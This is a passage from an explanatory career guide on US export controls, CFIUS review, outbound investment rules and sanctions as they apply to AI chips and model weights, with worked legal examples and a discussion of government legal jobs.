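# Careers in export control and national security law for AI chips and models

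## How United States law controls AI chips and models

Export controls are rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, and who may receive them. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on items with both civilian and military uses, and issues licenses to export them. Since October 2022, these controls have covered the chips that companies use to train and run advanced artificial intelligence.

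Lawyers who know this field work in government agencies and Congress, at law firms, and at the companies that design AI chips or rent out time on them. Some draft the rules. Others apply for licenses, vet customers, or defend a company after its products have ended up somewhere they are not allowed. For someone who enters the field to affect how AI develops, the important question is how much a lawyer's work changes who obtains frontier computing power or models, compared with what would happen if someone else held the job. That depends on politics, on smuggling, and on how much the law leaves to judgment, since a rule that leaves nothing to judgment gives the same result whoever applies it.

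### Why governments control chips rather than data or algorithms

Training a frontier model takes data, algorithms and a very large amount of computing power, or compute. Compute governance means influencing AI development by controlling or monitoring access to compute. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues gave an early, full account of the idea in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

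The argument for regulating AI through chips rests on their physical properties and concentrated supply. A large AI data center holds tens of thousands of chips and can draw as much electricity as a town, so it is hard to hide. A seller can refuse to hand over a chip, whereas anyone with a copy of a dataset or a published algorithm can make another for almost nothing. Officials can also count chips and rate their speed to estimate what a buyer could train with them. A handful of companies, led by Nvidia, design the leading AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines that print their finest features. A rule that binds those companies therefore affects most of the world's supply.

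Sastry, Heim and colleagues acknowledged that better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability, and that a blunt control can invade privacy or concentrate power. Two other weaknesses matter a good deal for the law. A chip in Malaysia can do work for a user in Shanghai over a network, so regulators cannot tell who is using chips by counting them at the border. A trained model's weights are a file of numbers that is as easy to copy as any other data, so the case for controlling chips is much stronger than the case for controlling models by the same means. American practice has followed the same pattern, with the chip controls outlasting the one control that BIS wrote specifically for model weights.

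### The questions an export lawyer asks

Congress gave BIS most of its authority in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4813. Additional authorities*, the Commerce Secretary acts on the President's behalf, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. The Secretary's powers include keeping a list of controlled items, prohibiting unauthorized exports and requiring licenses. ECRA also lets BIS put a rule into force without first publishing a proposal and taking comments, which most agencies must do. BIS often uses interim final rules, which take effect before the agency has considered public comments, so the law can change overnight, as it has several times.

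The detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which a lawyer works through in a fairly fixed order. For example, suppose a California company wants to sell 1,000 Nvidia H100s, data center chips introduced in 2022, to a cloud company in Singapore whose parent is headquartered in Beijing. TSMC made the chips in Taiwan, and they will go directly from there to Singapore.

The lawyer first has to establish whether the EAR apply. If neither the item nor the activity is "subject to the EAR," the exporter has no obligations under them (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Anything physically in the United States is subject to the EAR, as are American-made goods wherever they are and foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American content. The EAR cover shipments out of the United States, shipments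 between foreign countries, and transfers within a foreign country.

The foreign direct product rule can bring even goods with no American parts under the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024) extends US jurisdiction to a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a factory that is itself such a product or relies on a major component that is. Chip factories around the world use American machines for deposition, etching and inspection, and chip designers use American design software, so the chips in the example are subject to the EAR even though they never entered the United States. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a law firm's guide, counts more than a dozen versions of the rule, each covering particular items,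 countries or companies.

BIS has read this power very broadly. In May 2025 it warned that using Chinese AI chips risks violating US export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The warning covered specific Ascend chips, which Huawei designs largely for sale in China. BIS reasoned that designing or producing such chips had very likely required a US license. It then cited General Prohibition 10 of the EAR, which forbids people to buy, finance, use or service an item when they know that a violation has occurred in connection with it. On that reasoning, a data center in a third country could break US law by using such a chip.

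#### Classifying the chip

The Commerce Control List gives each sensitive item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090, and the computers and circuit boards that contain them fall under 4A090. An item that is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) but not on the list is classified as EAR99, and exporters can send it to most places without a license.

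Whether a chip belongs in 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), a measure of speed adjusted for the precision of the arithmetic:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of what a neural network does. The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers, such as 16 or 8 bits. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

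Nvidia's specification for the most powerful version of the H100 gives about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 494.7 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.7 × 16, or about 15,800. The TPP is the same at 8 bits, because the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. The data sheet's headline figure is 1,979 trillion, which assumes "sparsity," a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in the data. BIS counts only dense arithmetic, without the shortcut, so using the headline figure would double the true TPP. As a rough cross-check, the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or about 15,800 each.

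The stricter paragraph, 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimeters, is at least 5.92. The density test keeps designers from escaping the control by selling the same computing power in smaller chips. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimeters, a density of about 19, and a TPP more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

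These rules leave a lawyer little to argue about, except whether a chip's maker designed or marketed it for data centers, which affects how the rules treat some chips. BIS introduced this distinction in October 2023, according to Blank Rome's *Breaking down the Latest National Security Tech Regulations*.

#### The destination, the user and the use

The EAR sort countries into groups, and Country Group D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo, including China. Under the 2023 rules, an exporter needs a license to send advanced AI chips to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to 43 other countries, many of them in the Middle East and Central Asia. In November 2026, BIS extended this requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, meaning the movement of chips to a user or place that the law does not allow. Sales in these five countries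 to buyers with American parent companies are exempt from the added requirement if the seller files certain reports.

Since November 2023 an exporter has also needed a license to send these chips to a company anywhere in the world if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS restated this requirement on May 31, 2026, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) describes. For the previous year, BIS had declined to enforce a different set of chip rules. The sale in the example needs a license because of both the destination and the buyer's Beijing parent, though the parent alone would have been enough.

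The lawyer then checks the other party to the deal. The Entity List names foreign parties that exporters need a license to send controlled items to. For most of them, the restriction covers everything subject to the EAR, even office equipment. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the restriction to affiliates of certain listed companies, then suspended the change within weeks. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through January 10, 2027. For now, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company is not automatically restricted, though a careful lawyer would treat its ownership as a warning.

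End-use controls require a license because of what the buyer will do with an item, even if the item could otherwise be exported without one. They cover work on missiles and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, as well as military intelligence, certain supercomputers and the production of advanced chips in China. Since November 2026 they have also covered data centers abroad that sell large amounts of remote computing to Chinese companies.

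Most end-use controls apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. The EAR defines that word more broadly than people ordinarily use it. The definition covers both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists or will come about. The Bureau of Industry and Security can infer that awareness from conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of them. A sales manager who suspects that a customer is a front and deliberately avoids asking has knowledge. Item-based controls and Entity List restrictions are stricter, because a company can violate them without any knowledge.

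The definition dates from 1996, but BIS has only recently relied on all of it. According to Morgan Lewis, a July 2025 settlement was the first of its kind to base a corporate penalty, in this case $140 million, on an exporter's "reason to know." BIS's May 2025 guidance lists eleven new warning signs for sales of AI chips, including a customer who will not disclose where its parent company is headquartered and a data center that cannot confirm it has the power and cooling to run the chips it has ordered. BIS also advises extra scrutiny of any data center that can power more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips.

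A lawyer's judgment matters much more here than in classification. Someone has to decide how many questions are enough and whether the answers are believable, and tell the sales team to wait if they are not. Morgan Lewis says that compliance involves many subjective judgments about facts and risks, and that many of them will be wrong.

#### Exceptions

Even when the EAR require a license, a license exception may remove the need to apply for one. In October 2023 BIS created the Notified Advanced Computing exception, which requires an exporter to notify BIS before shipping certain chips and lets the shipment go ahead if BIS does not object. The most powerful data center chips do not qualify. Another exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, lets private companies move chips for development, production and storage if neither the companies nor the final customers are tied to Macau or a D:5 country.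 Neither exception covers the seller in the example, who must apply for a license.

### How four departments review a license application

BIS examines the item, its end use, the reliability of every party to the transaction and any available intelligence, under the regulations that the Bureau of Industry and Security publishes. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State each have the authority to review any application. (The posted text also gives that authority to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which closed in 1999.)

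Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995, sets the procedure for resolving disagreements between departments. A reviewing department normally has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If the departments disagree, the case goes to an interagency Operating Committee, whose chair comes from Commerce and decides after hearing the other departments. A department that objects can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, which votes. Further appeals go to a cabinet-level board and then to the President. In practice, Commerce decides unless another department thinks a case is important enough to take up its senior officials' time.

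The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must resolve each license application or refer it to the President within 90 calendar days of registering it, under its *§ 750.4 Procedures for processing license applications*. The wait can be longer because BIS may hold an application without action in certain circumstances. If BIS intends to deny an application, it sends the applicant a letter giving its reason. The denial follows 45 days later unless BIS accepts the applicant's argument against it. Replying to that letter is the main chance for the applicant's lawyer to change the result.

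The outcome of a license application depends heavily on the review policy BIS has set for that type of export. An applicant should expect a license under a presumption of approval, unless something is wrong, and a refusal under a presumption of denial. Case-by-case review has no presumption either way and leaves the most room for officials' discretion and for advocacy. The Singapore cloud company with the Beijing parent faces a presumption of denial.

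### How the rules changed between 2022 and 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022. They covered a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips with slower connections, and sold them legally in China. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap. It dropped the connection test and added thresholds for total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, along with the license requirement based on a buyer's headquarters.

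These rules were aimed at China and at countries through which chips might reach China. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS went much further with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country in the world, and then relaxed that requirement by tiers:

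- Companies based in 18 allies and partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally receive chips there under a license exception.
- Macau and the D:5 countries faced a presumption of denial.
- Every other country had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. An agreement with the US government could double it.

A single buyer outside the arms-embargoed countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 chips, without the order counting toward its country's allocation. Large cloud companies could apply for an authorization to build data centers in many countries at once. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025), an American company with this authorization had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could put no more than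 25% outside the partner countries, and no more than 7% in any single non-partner country. Perkins Coie considered the controls and exceptions arguably the most complex that BIS had ever issued.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it at some point, but the text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months. In February 2026, Morgan Lewis was still warning clients not to base long-term plans on the nonenforcement policy, because this administration or a later one could reverse it.

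On January 15, 2026 BIS eased the controls on China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can move data to and from its memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Manufacturers' published specifications give these approximate results:

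| Chip | Dense 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

BIS gives the H200 and the MI325X as examples. The TPP limit is less than 1% above the MI325X's TPP, which suggests that officials chose the chips first and then set the limits to fit them.

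The conditions are demanding. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and total shipments of it to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. An independent laboratory based in the United States must test samples there before export. The Chinese recipient must vet its own customers so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips remotely. The applicant must list any remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and certify that the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. Those certifications are partly forecasts, so a company needs careful drafting to sign one safely. BIS expected about 100 additional applications a year.

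The change applies only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. If the Beijing parent in the earlier example bought H100s for a data center in Beijing, and the seller routed them through the United States for testing, BIS would consider the application case by case. Oddly, an application to send the same chips to the company's subsidiary in Singapore would still face a presumption of denial.

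BIS finally removed the AI Diffusion Rule from its regulations in November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the same interim final rule that added the five countries and the control on remote computing. That interim rule refers to AI as "Super Intelligence," or SI, under an executive order. The removal ended the global licensing system and its country allocations. BIS kept the exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

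### What controls on models remain

The AI Diffusion Rule also contained the first export control written for AI models. BIS created a new classification, ECCN 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Perkins Coie estimated that this was roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models at the time. Sending such weights to any country would have required a license, with an exception for companies that were based in the partner countries and met security standards for storing the weights. Most other recipients would have faced a presumption of denial.

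BIS also added a foreign direct product rule for weights. If a company abroad trained a model above the threshold on chips subject to the EAR, the weights would also have been subject to the EAR. Nearly all leading AI chips are subject to the EAR, so BIS could have claimed jurisdiction over most frontier models, including those no American had worked on.

The control deliberately excluded open-weight models and any closed model less capable than the best open one. So each time a developer anywhere published a stronger open model, the control would have covered fewer closed models. BIS never enforced the control, and in November 2026 it deleted ECCN 4E091.

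No export classification now exists specifically for model weights. Published weights, like other published information, are outside the EAR. Unpublished weights held by an American developer are subject to the EAR as software or technology, but without an entry of their own they most likely fall into EAR99. If so, a developer could send a frontier model's weights to an ordinary commercial company in China without a license, provided the company was not on the Entity List and the developer had no knowledge of a forbidden end use. The main reason developers do not do this is that the weights are their most valuable trade secret.

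General export controls still apply to model weights. An exporter needs a license to send weights to most parties on the Entity List or to embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. The end-use controls on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence also cover weights. In May 2025 BIS issued a policy statement, which Morgan Lewis discusses, aimed at foreign data centers with Chinese customers. BIS warned that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable such end uses in China and other D:5 countries, and drew attention to the broad definition of "knowledge". A company that rents out chips for a training run could therefore need a license because of the model's intended use. This control depends on someone knowing, or having reason to know, that use before the model exists.

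Export controls mostly don't restrict ordinary use of a model over the internet. BIS has long held that a company exports nothing when it lets foreigners use software on a US server, as long as they cannot download it and receive no code or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley describes this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), and reads the November 2026 rule as narrowing BIS's position on remote access without overturning it. A person in China who sends questions to a closed American model receives answers but not the weights. Treasury Department sanctions, a separate body of law, may still forbid providing the service to a person in Iran.

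## Investment screening and sanctions for AI chips and models

A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips could try to buy a stake in an American company that designs them, or raise American money to develop its own. Export law governs goods and technology, so it mostly doesn't cover these deals, but three other bodies of law do. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investment in American businesses. The outbound investment rule restricts American investment in Chinese chip, quantum and AI companies. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs sanctions, which forbid nearly all dealings with the people and companies on its main list. The Treasury Department chairs CFIUS and administers the outbound investment rule and sanctions.

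### How CFIUS reviews a deal

CFIUS has nine member agencies, as Mondaq's *Unsheathing Its Sword* explains. They include Treasury, Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice, State and Homeland Security. The committee can review any deal that gives a foreign person control of an American business. Control means the power to decide important matters, such as the budget or the sale of major assets, so a minority shareholder can have it.

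Since 2020 CFIUS has also been able to review smaller investments in businesses that develop critical technology, run critical infrastructure or hold sensitive personal data on Americans. It has jurisdiction if the investor gets a board or observer seat, access to nonpublic technical information, or a role in decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data. It cannot review a purely passive stake. Separate rules cover land near certain military sites.

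Most CFIUS filings are voluntary, but companies file because CFIUS generally cannot reopen a deal it has cleared and can review an uncleared one years after closing. Suirui, a Chinese company, bought the California video-processing company Jupiter Systems in 2020, and in July 2025 President Trump ordered Suirui to sell it. The Justice Department sued to enforce the order on February 9, 2026, in the first federal court case of its kind, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Files First Ever Complaint to Enforce CFIUS Divestment Order* (2026).

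#### When an export classification forces a filing

The parties must file at least 30 days before closing in two situations. The first is when the investor is acquiring at least 25% of the votes in one of the three sensitive kinds of business, and a single foreign government owns at least 49% of the investor. The second is when the American business designs or makes a critical technology and would need a license to export it to the investor. This second rule applies even if nobody plans to export anything, and most license exceptions don't remove the requirement to file.

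If a startup designs a data center chip powerful enough for ECCN 3A090, the chip is a critical technology because BIS controls it for reasons of regional stability. Exporting the chip to the United Arab Emirates requires a license, so an Abu Dhabi fund that wants 2% of the startup and an observer seat on its board must file with CFIUS. The chip would not trigger a filing for a German fund, since exporting it to Germany requires no license. But the test also covers anyone who holds 25% or more of the votes in the investor, so the German fund would have to file if a Chinese company held that share of its votes. A lawyer who misclassifies the chip will therefore probably also be wrong about whether a CFIUS filing is required.

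Using or renting controlled chips doesn't make an AI developer a critical-technology business, because the business has to design, make, test or develop the technology itself. ECCN 4E091, the deleted classification for model weights, would probably have put frontier developers in that category. Without it, a chip startup with ten engineers may have to file with the government for an investment that a leading AI developer could accept without filing.

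#### Time limits and mitigation

Parties can file a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses within 30 days. It may then clear the deal, ask for a full notice, start its own review, or say that it cannot reach a conclusion. For complicated deals, lawyers usually skip this step and file a notice:

1. CFIUS staff comment on a draft, and the clock starts only when they accept the final version as complete.
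2. The review lasts up to 45 days.
3. If concerns remain, an investigation takes up to 45 more, with a 15-day extension in extraordinary circumstances.
4. If CFIUS sends the case to the President, he has 15 days to decide.

The formal maximum is 120 days. Parties who need longer can ask to withdraw and refile the notice, which restarts the time limit.

Most of the bargaining is over mitigation, the conditions that reduce a risk enough for CFIUS to let a deal proceed. A mitigation agreement for an AI company might bar the investor's staff from seeing source code or model weights, keep user data on American servers, and require a government-approved security officer. It would usually also require an outside auditor, regular reports and government inspections. President Trump's America First Investment Policy of February 2025 told agencies to prefer concrete steps that a company can finish by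 a set date over open-ended obligations.

The maximum penalty for breaking an agreement is now the greatest of $5 million per violation, the value of the transaction and the value of the foreign investor's interest. It used to be the greater of $250,000 per violation and the value of the transaction, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*.

A government lawyer has discretion here because the statute doesn't define how much access to model weights is too much. The limit depends on what the agencies ask for and what the parties will accept.

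### What the outbound investment rule bans

The outbound investment rule, 31 CFR Part 850, took effect on January 2, 2025. It applies to American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and makes them responsible for foreign companies they control. It covers buying shares, forming joint ventures and several other ways of investing in companies in or connected to China, including Hong Kong and Macau.

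Treasury doesn't approve these deals in advance. The investor decides whether a deal is banned, notifiable or neither, and has 30 days after closing to notify Treasury if it has to. For AI, the answer can depend on how much computation the Chinese company used to train a system. Pillsbury's *Prohibited and Notifiable Transactions* sets out the current thresholds:

| Computational operations used in training | Treatment of the investment |
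|---|---|
| More than 10^25 | Banned |
| More than 10^24, using primarily biological sequence data | Banned |
| More than 10^23, but below the applicable ban threshold | Notifiable |

The rule covers some uses of AI regardless of compute. It bans investment in a company whose AI system is exclusively for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance, or that intends its system for such a use. Investors must notify the government when they invest in companies with AI systems for certain other uses, such as controlling robots.

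Ten thousand H100s running at about 40% of their rated 16-bit speed would reach 10^25 operations in roughly a month. Training DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model behind the R1 system that alarmed American investors in January 2025, took an estimated 3.3 × 10^24. That figure comes from the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data, applied to 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. On compute alone, an American could have invested in the model's developer after the rule took effect and would only have had to file a form.

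The US Treasury received only about 100 notifications in the first 21 months of its outbound investment program, according to its proposal for a new rule, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). That figure excludes deals that investors dropped because of the existing rule, which are probably the more important effect and are much harder to count.

Treasury's first penalty under its Outbound Investment Security Program was for an AI investment of about $92,478. On April 19, 2025, a Chinese fund controlled by the American company Amidi invested that amount in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. Amidi failed to notify Treasury, whose staff found the deal by monitoring the market. Treasury fined Amidi $200,000, more than twice the investment, according to the department's announcement, reprinted in *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment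 Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026). The maximum fine is roughly $370,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, according to FTI Consulting's *Rethinking Outbound Investment Compliance*. The investment itself was legal, so a lawyer who caught the filing requirement in time would have prevented the fine without stopping the deal.

#### The December 2025 statute and Treasury's proposal

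The program was originally based on an executive order, which a later president could have revoked. On December 18, 2025, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, wrote the program into law as part of the annual defense bill. The act extends the program to more countries, including Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, and adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the sectors it covers. Treasury may also publish a list of covered foreign companies, according to Skadden's *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026). Such a list would help investors tell which companies are covered.

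Congress authorized $150 million for the program in each of two fiscal years. By comparison, CFIUS had an operating budget of about $45 million in fiscal 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *President Trump Signs COINS Act Codifying and Expanding Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026). Congress still has to appropriate the money. If it does, the program, which handles about five notifications a month, could hire many more investigators and lawyers.

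Treasury published its proposed rule on October 22, 2026. Comments are due by December 7, and the statute requires a final rule by March 13, 2027. HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) stresses that Part 850 stays in force until then.

The proposal would drop the compute thresholds and ban investment in Chinese developers of any AI system. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* attributes this to the pace of the technology, which has made it hard to identify advanced models with one benchmark. The definition would include agent software, industrial robots and drones. The proposal would therefore appear to ban the Noematrix investment outright, since that deal exceeded the $50,000 minimum that Wiseman and Tang report in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026).

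The proposal would also cover a company anywhere, including one that has moved out of China, if a Chinese person can direct its management, by contract or otherwise. Treasury looked into an investment by Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, in Manus AI, a Chinese startup that relocated to Singapore, but Rhodium Group says officials struggled to justify the review after the move. The proposal would also ban deals that now only require notification if the target is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which has nearly 200 names according to Faegre Drinker's *The Intel Report* (2026).

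If Treasury adopts the proposal, nobody will need to estimate training compute, so lawyers will argue less about AI and more about who really directs a company.

### Sanctions and the two 50 percent rules

OFAC's main tool is blocking. When it puts a person or company on the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List), Americans must freeze any of that party's property they hold and report it to OFAC. The party still owns the property but cannot sell or use it. Americans may not pay the party, sell to it, invest in it or accept its investment without an OFAC license.

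A company is also blocked if listed parties own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly. OFAC adds their shares together, so if one listed person owns 30% of a company and another owns 20%, the company is blocked even though it isn't on any list. Only ownership counts, so a company isn't blocked just because a listed person runs it and owns 49%, although OFAC warns Americans to be careful with such companies.

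Civil liability is strict, so OFAC can penalize a company that had no idea it was dealing with a blocked party, but criminal charges require willfulness. A company may reduce a civil penalty through good screening or by reporting a possible violation itself (voluntary self-disclosure), but neither excuses the violation. Penalties can be far larger than Amidi's. In June 2025 OFAC fined GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture firm, about $216 million, mostly for managing an investment for a sanctioned Russian billionaire.

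The Entity List is much narrower:

| | SDN List | Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| What needs a license | Nearly any dealing by an American | Sending the party items subject to the EAR |
| The party's property | Blocked | Unaffected |
| Companies that listed parties own 50% or more of | Blocked | Not automatically restricted at present |
| Civil liability without knowledge | Yes | Yes |

Major Chinese chip companies such as Huawei and SMIC are on the Entity List but not the SDN List, so an American can buy a phone from Huawei but needs a license to send it a controlled chip. Blocking companies that large would disrupt a lot of ordinary trade, which is probably one reason OFAC hasn't done it.

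The difference in the table's third row comes from the suspension of BIS's Affiliates Rule, which applied Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed entities, alone or together (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The rule was harsher than OFAC's version in one respect: a company with several listed owners was subject to the strictest restrictions that applied to any of them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of New Affiliates Rule*. An exporter who knew of a listed owner but couldn't determine its share also had to get a license.

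BIS suspended the rule after an agreement with China. The latest extension runs through January 10, 2027, and China has matched it by suspending its own export controls on 16 American entities for two more months, as Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports. A lawyer working on a deal that will close in February 2027 has to plan for the rule's possible return.

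### One investment under all three regimes

Suppose an Abu Dhabi government fund sets up a holding company to invest in an American AI developer. The fund owns 70% of the holding company, a Chinese AI company owns 20%, and a private Chinese investor owns 10%. The holding company will pay $500 million for 10% of the developer and an observer seat on its board. The developer's chatbot stores identifiable health information about several million Americans, and the developer trains some of its models on H100s that it rents in Malaysia.

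The health data and the observer seat give CFIUS jurisdiction, but filing is voluntary because the stake is under 25% and the developer's unpublished weights are most likely not a critical technology. If the developer also designed its own 3A090 chip, the parties would have to file, because exporting the chip to Abu Dhabi requires a license.

The **outbound rule** doesn't apply to the purchase, because the money is coming into the United States. But suppose the Chinese AI company also asks the developer to put $20 million into a Shanghai joint venture that will train a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^24 operations. The developer would have to notify Treasury under the current rule and could not invest under the proposed one. Any American executive at the Abu Dhabi fund is already barred from directing banned investments in China. Under the proposal, she would also have to personally notify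 Treasury of any notifiable deals she knowingly directs.

**OFAC.** The lawyers find that the private Chinese investor is on the SDN List for buying Iranian oil. His 10% stake is too small for the sanctions to block the holding company as well, but the developer may not deal with him, even by signing a contract that he signs for the holding company. If he owned half of the company, the developer could not take its money, and an American bank that received the money would have to freeze it. Before signing, most deal teams would insist that he leave.

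The lawyers also have to consider export law. If the Chinese AI company is on the Entity List, the developer can accept its money but needs a license to send it unpublished weights or other controlled technology. A 10% stake does not affect the Malaysian chips. But if Chinese investors took over the developer, the data center would be renting to a company with a Chinese parent, and the chips there could need a license under the November 2026 control on remote computing.

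#### What each lawyer does

The lawyers on the deal teams see the transaction first. The investor's lawyers trace the owners of every fund in the chain, while the developer's lawyers classify its technology and screen the names against the lists. The two teams decide whether to file with CFIUS and write the contract so that neither side has to close without clearance. On these facts the parties could lawfully close without a filing, so private lawyers' advice may determine whether the government examines the deal before the investor gets its observer seat. The parties could also remove most of the risk by buying out both Chinese investors.

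At Treasury, CFIUS lawyers decide whether the committee has jurisdiction and whether the notice is complete. They manage the deadlines and look for deals that nobody filed. Treasury's Office of Global Transactions, which administers the outbound program according to Foreign Investment Watch, would receive the notice about the Shanghai joint venture. OFAC's lawyers would get involved if the parties asked for a license or reported a possible violation.

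Treasury usually shares the lead on a case with the agency that knows the most about the risk. Commerce lawyers check the developer's export classifications, Defense lawyers ask whether the armed forces depend on its models, and Justice lawyers study the user data and any counterintelligence concerns. The intelligence agencies assess the threat from the investors but have no vote. If the agencies want conditions, the lead agencies' lawyers draft the mitigation agreement and negotiate it with the deal teams. Their offices then monitor compliance, often for years, and Justice lawyers go to court if a company defies a presidential order.

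## The case for working in government

A lawyer who helps write an export rule affects every company that has to obey it, while a lawyer at a firm advises one client at a time. For AI chips, those companies include nearly every seller in the world, because the foreign direct product rule covers chips made in Taiwan. People who favor government work argue that no other job in the field gives one person as much influence over who can buy what.

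People who write export rules can point to single clauses that opened or closed a market. Nvidia escaped the October 2022 rule by cutting the connection speed of its A100 chip from 600 gigabytes per second to 400, and sold the result in China for about a year as the A800. The limits that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set in January 2026 made Nvidia's H200 eligible for export licenses to China. *Technical governance*, a career guide from the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, uses the A100 episode to argue that agreeing on a policy's goal is easier than writing a rule that achieves it. The guide names BIS as one of the main government employers for people who want to help.

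The episode is weaker evidence for lawyers than for engineers. 80,000 Hours is making the case for people with technical training, and the drafters in 2022 mostly needed someone who knew how cheaply Nvidia could slow a chip's connections. A clause that opens a market also doesn't guarantee sales. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China.

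Most government lawyers and officials in this field recommend things that someone else decides, so the strength of the case depends on the job:

| Job | Drafts | Can block | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce lawyer advising BIS | Legal advice, parts of rules, administrative charges | A rule or a penalty, by refusing to clear it | Commerce's General Counsel, the Attorney General, the President |
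| BIS policy analyst | Rules and published guidance | Little alone | BIS leaders, the White House |
| BIS licensing officer | License conditions, denial letters | An application, for a time | BIS managers, interagency committees |
| BIS enforcement agent | Subpoenas, warrant applications, case reports | A shipment | BIS leaders, prosecutors, judges |
| Justice Department prosecutor | Indictments, plea agreements | A criminal case, by declining it | Justice Department leaders, judges, juries |
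| Counsel to a congressional committee | Bills, amendments, subpoenas | Little without the chair's support | Committee members, party leaders, the President |

### How BIS makes a rule

The October 2023 rule, which closed the gap that Nvidia had used, went through the usual stages. BIS doesn't publish its drafts, so outsiders can see the procedure and the final text but can't tell whose arguments prevailed.

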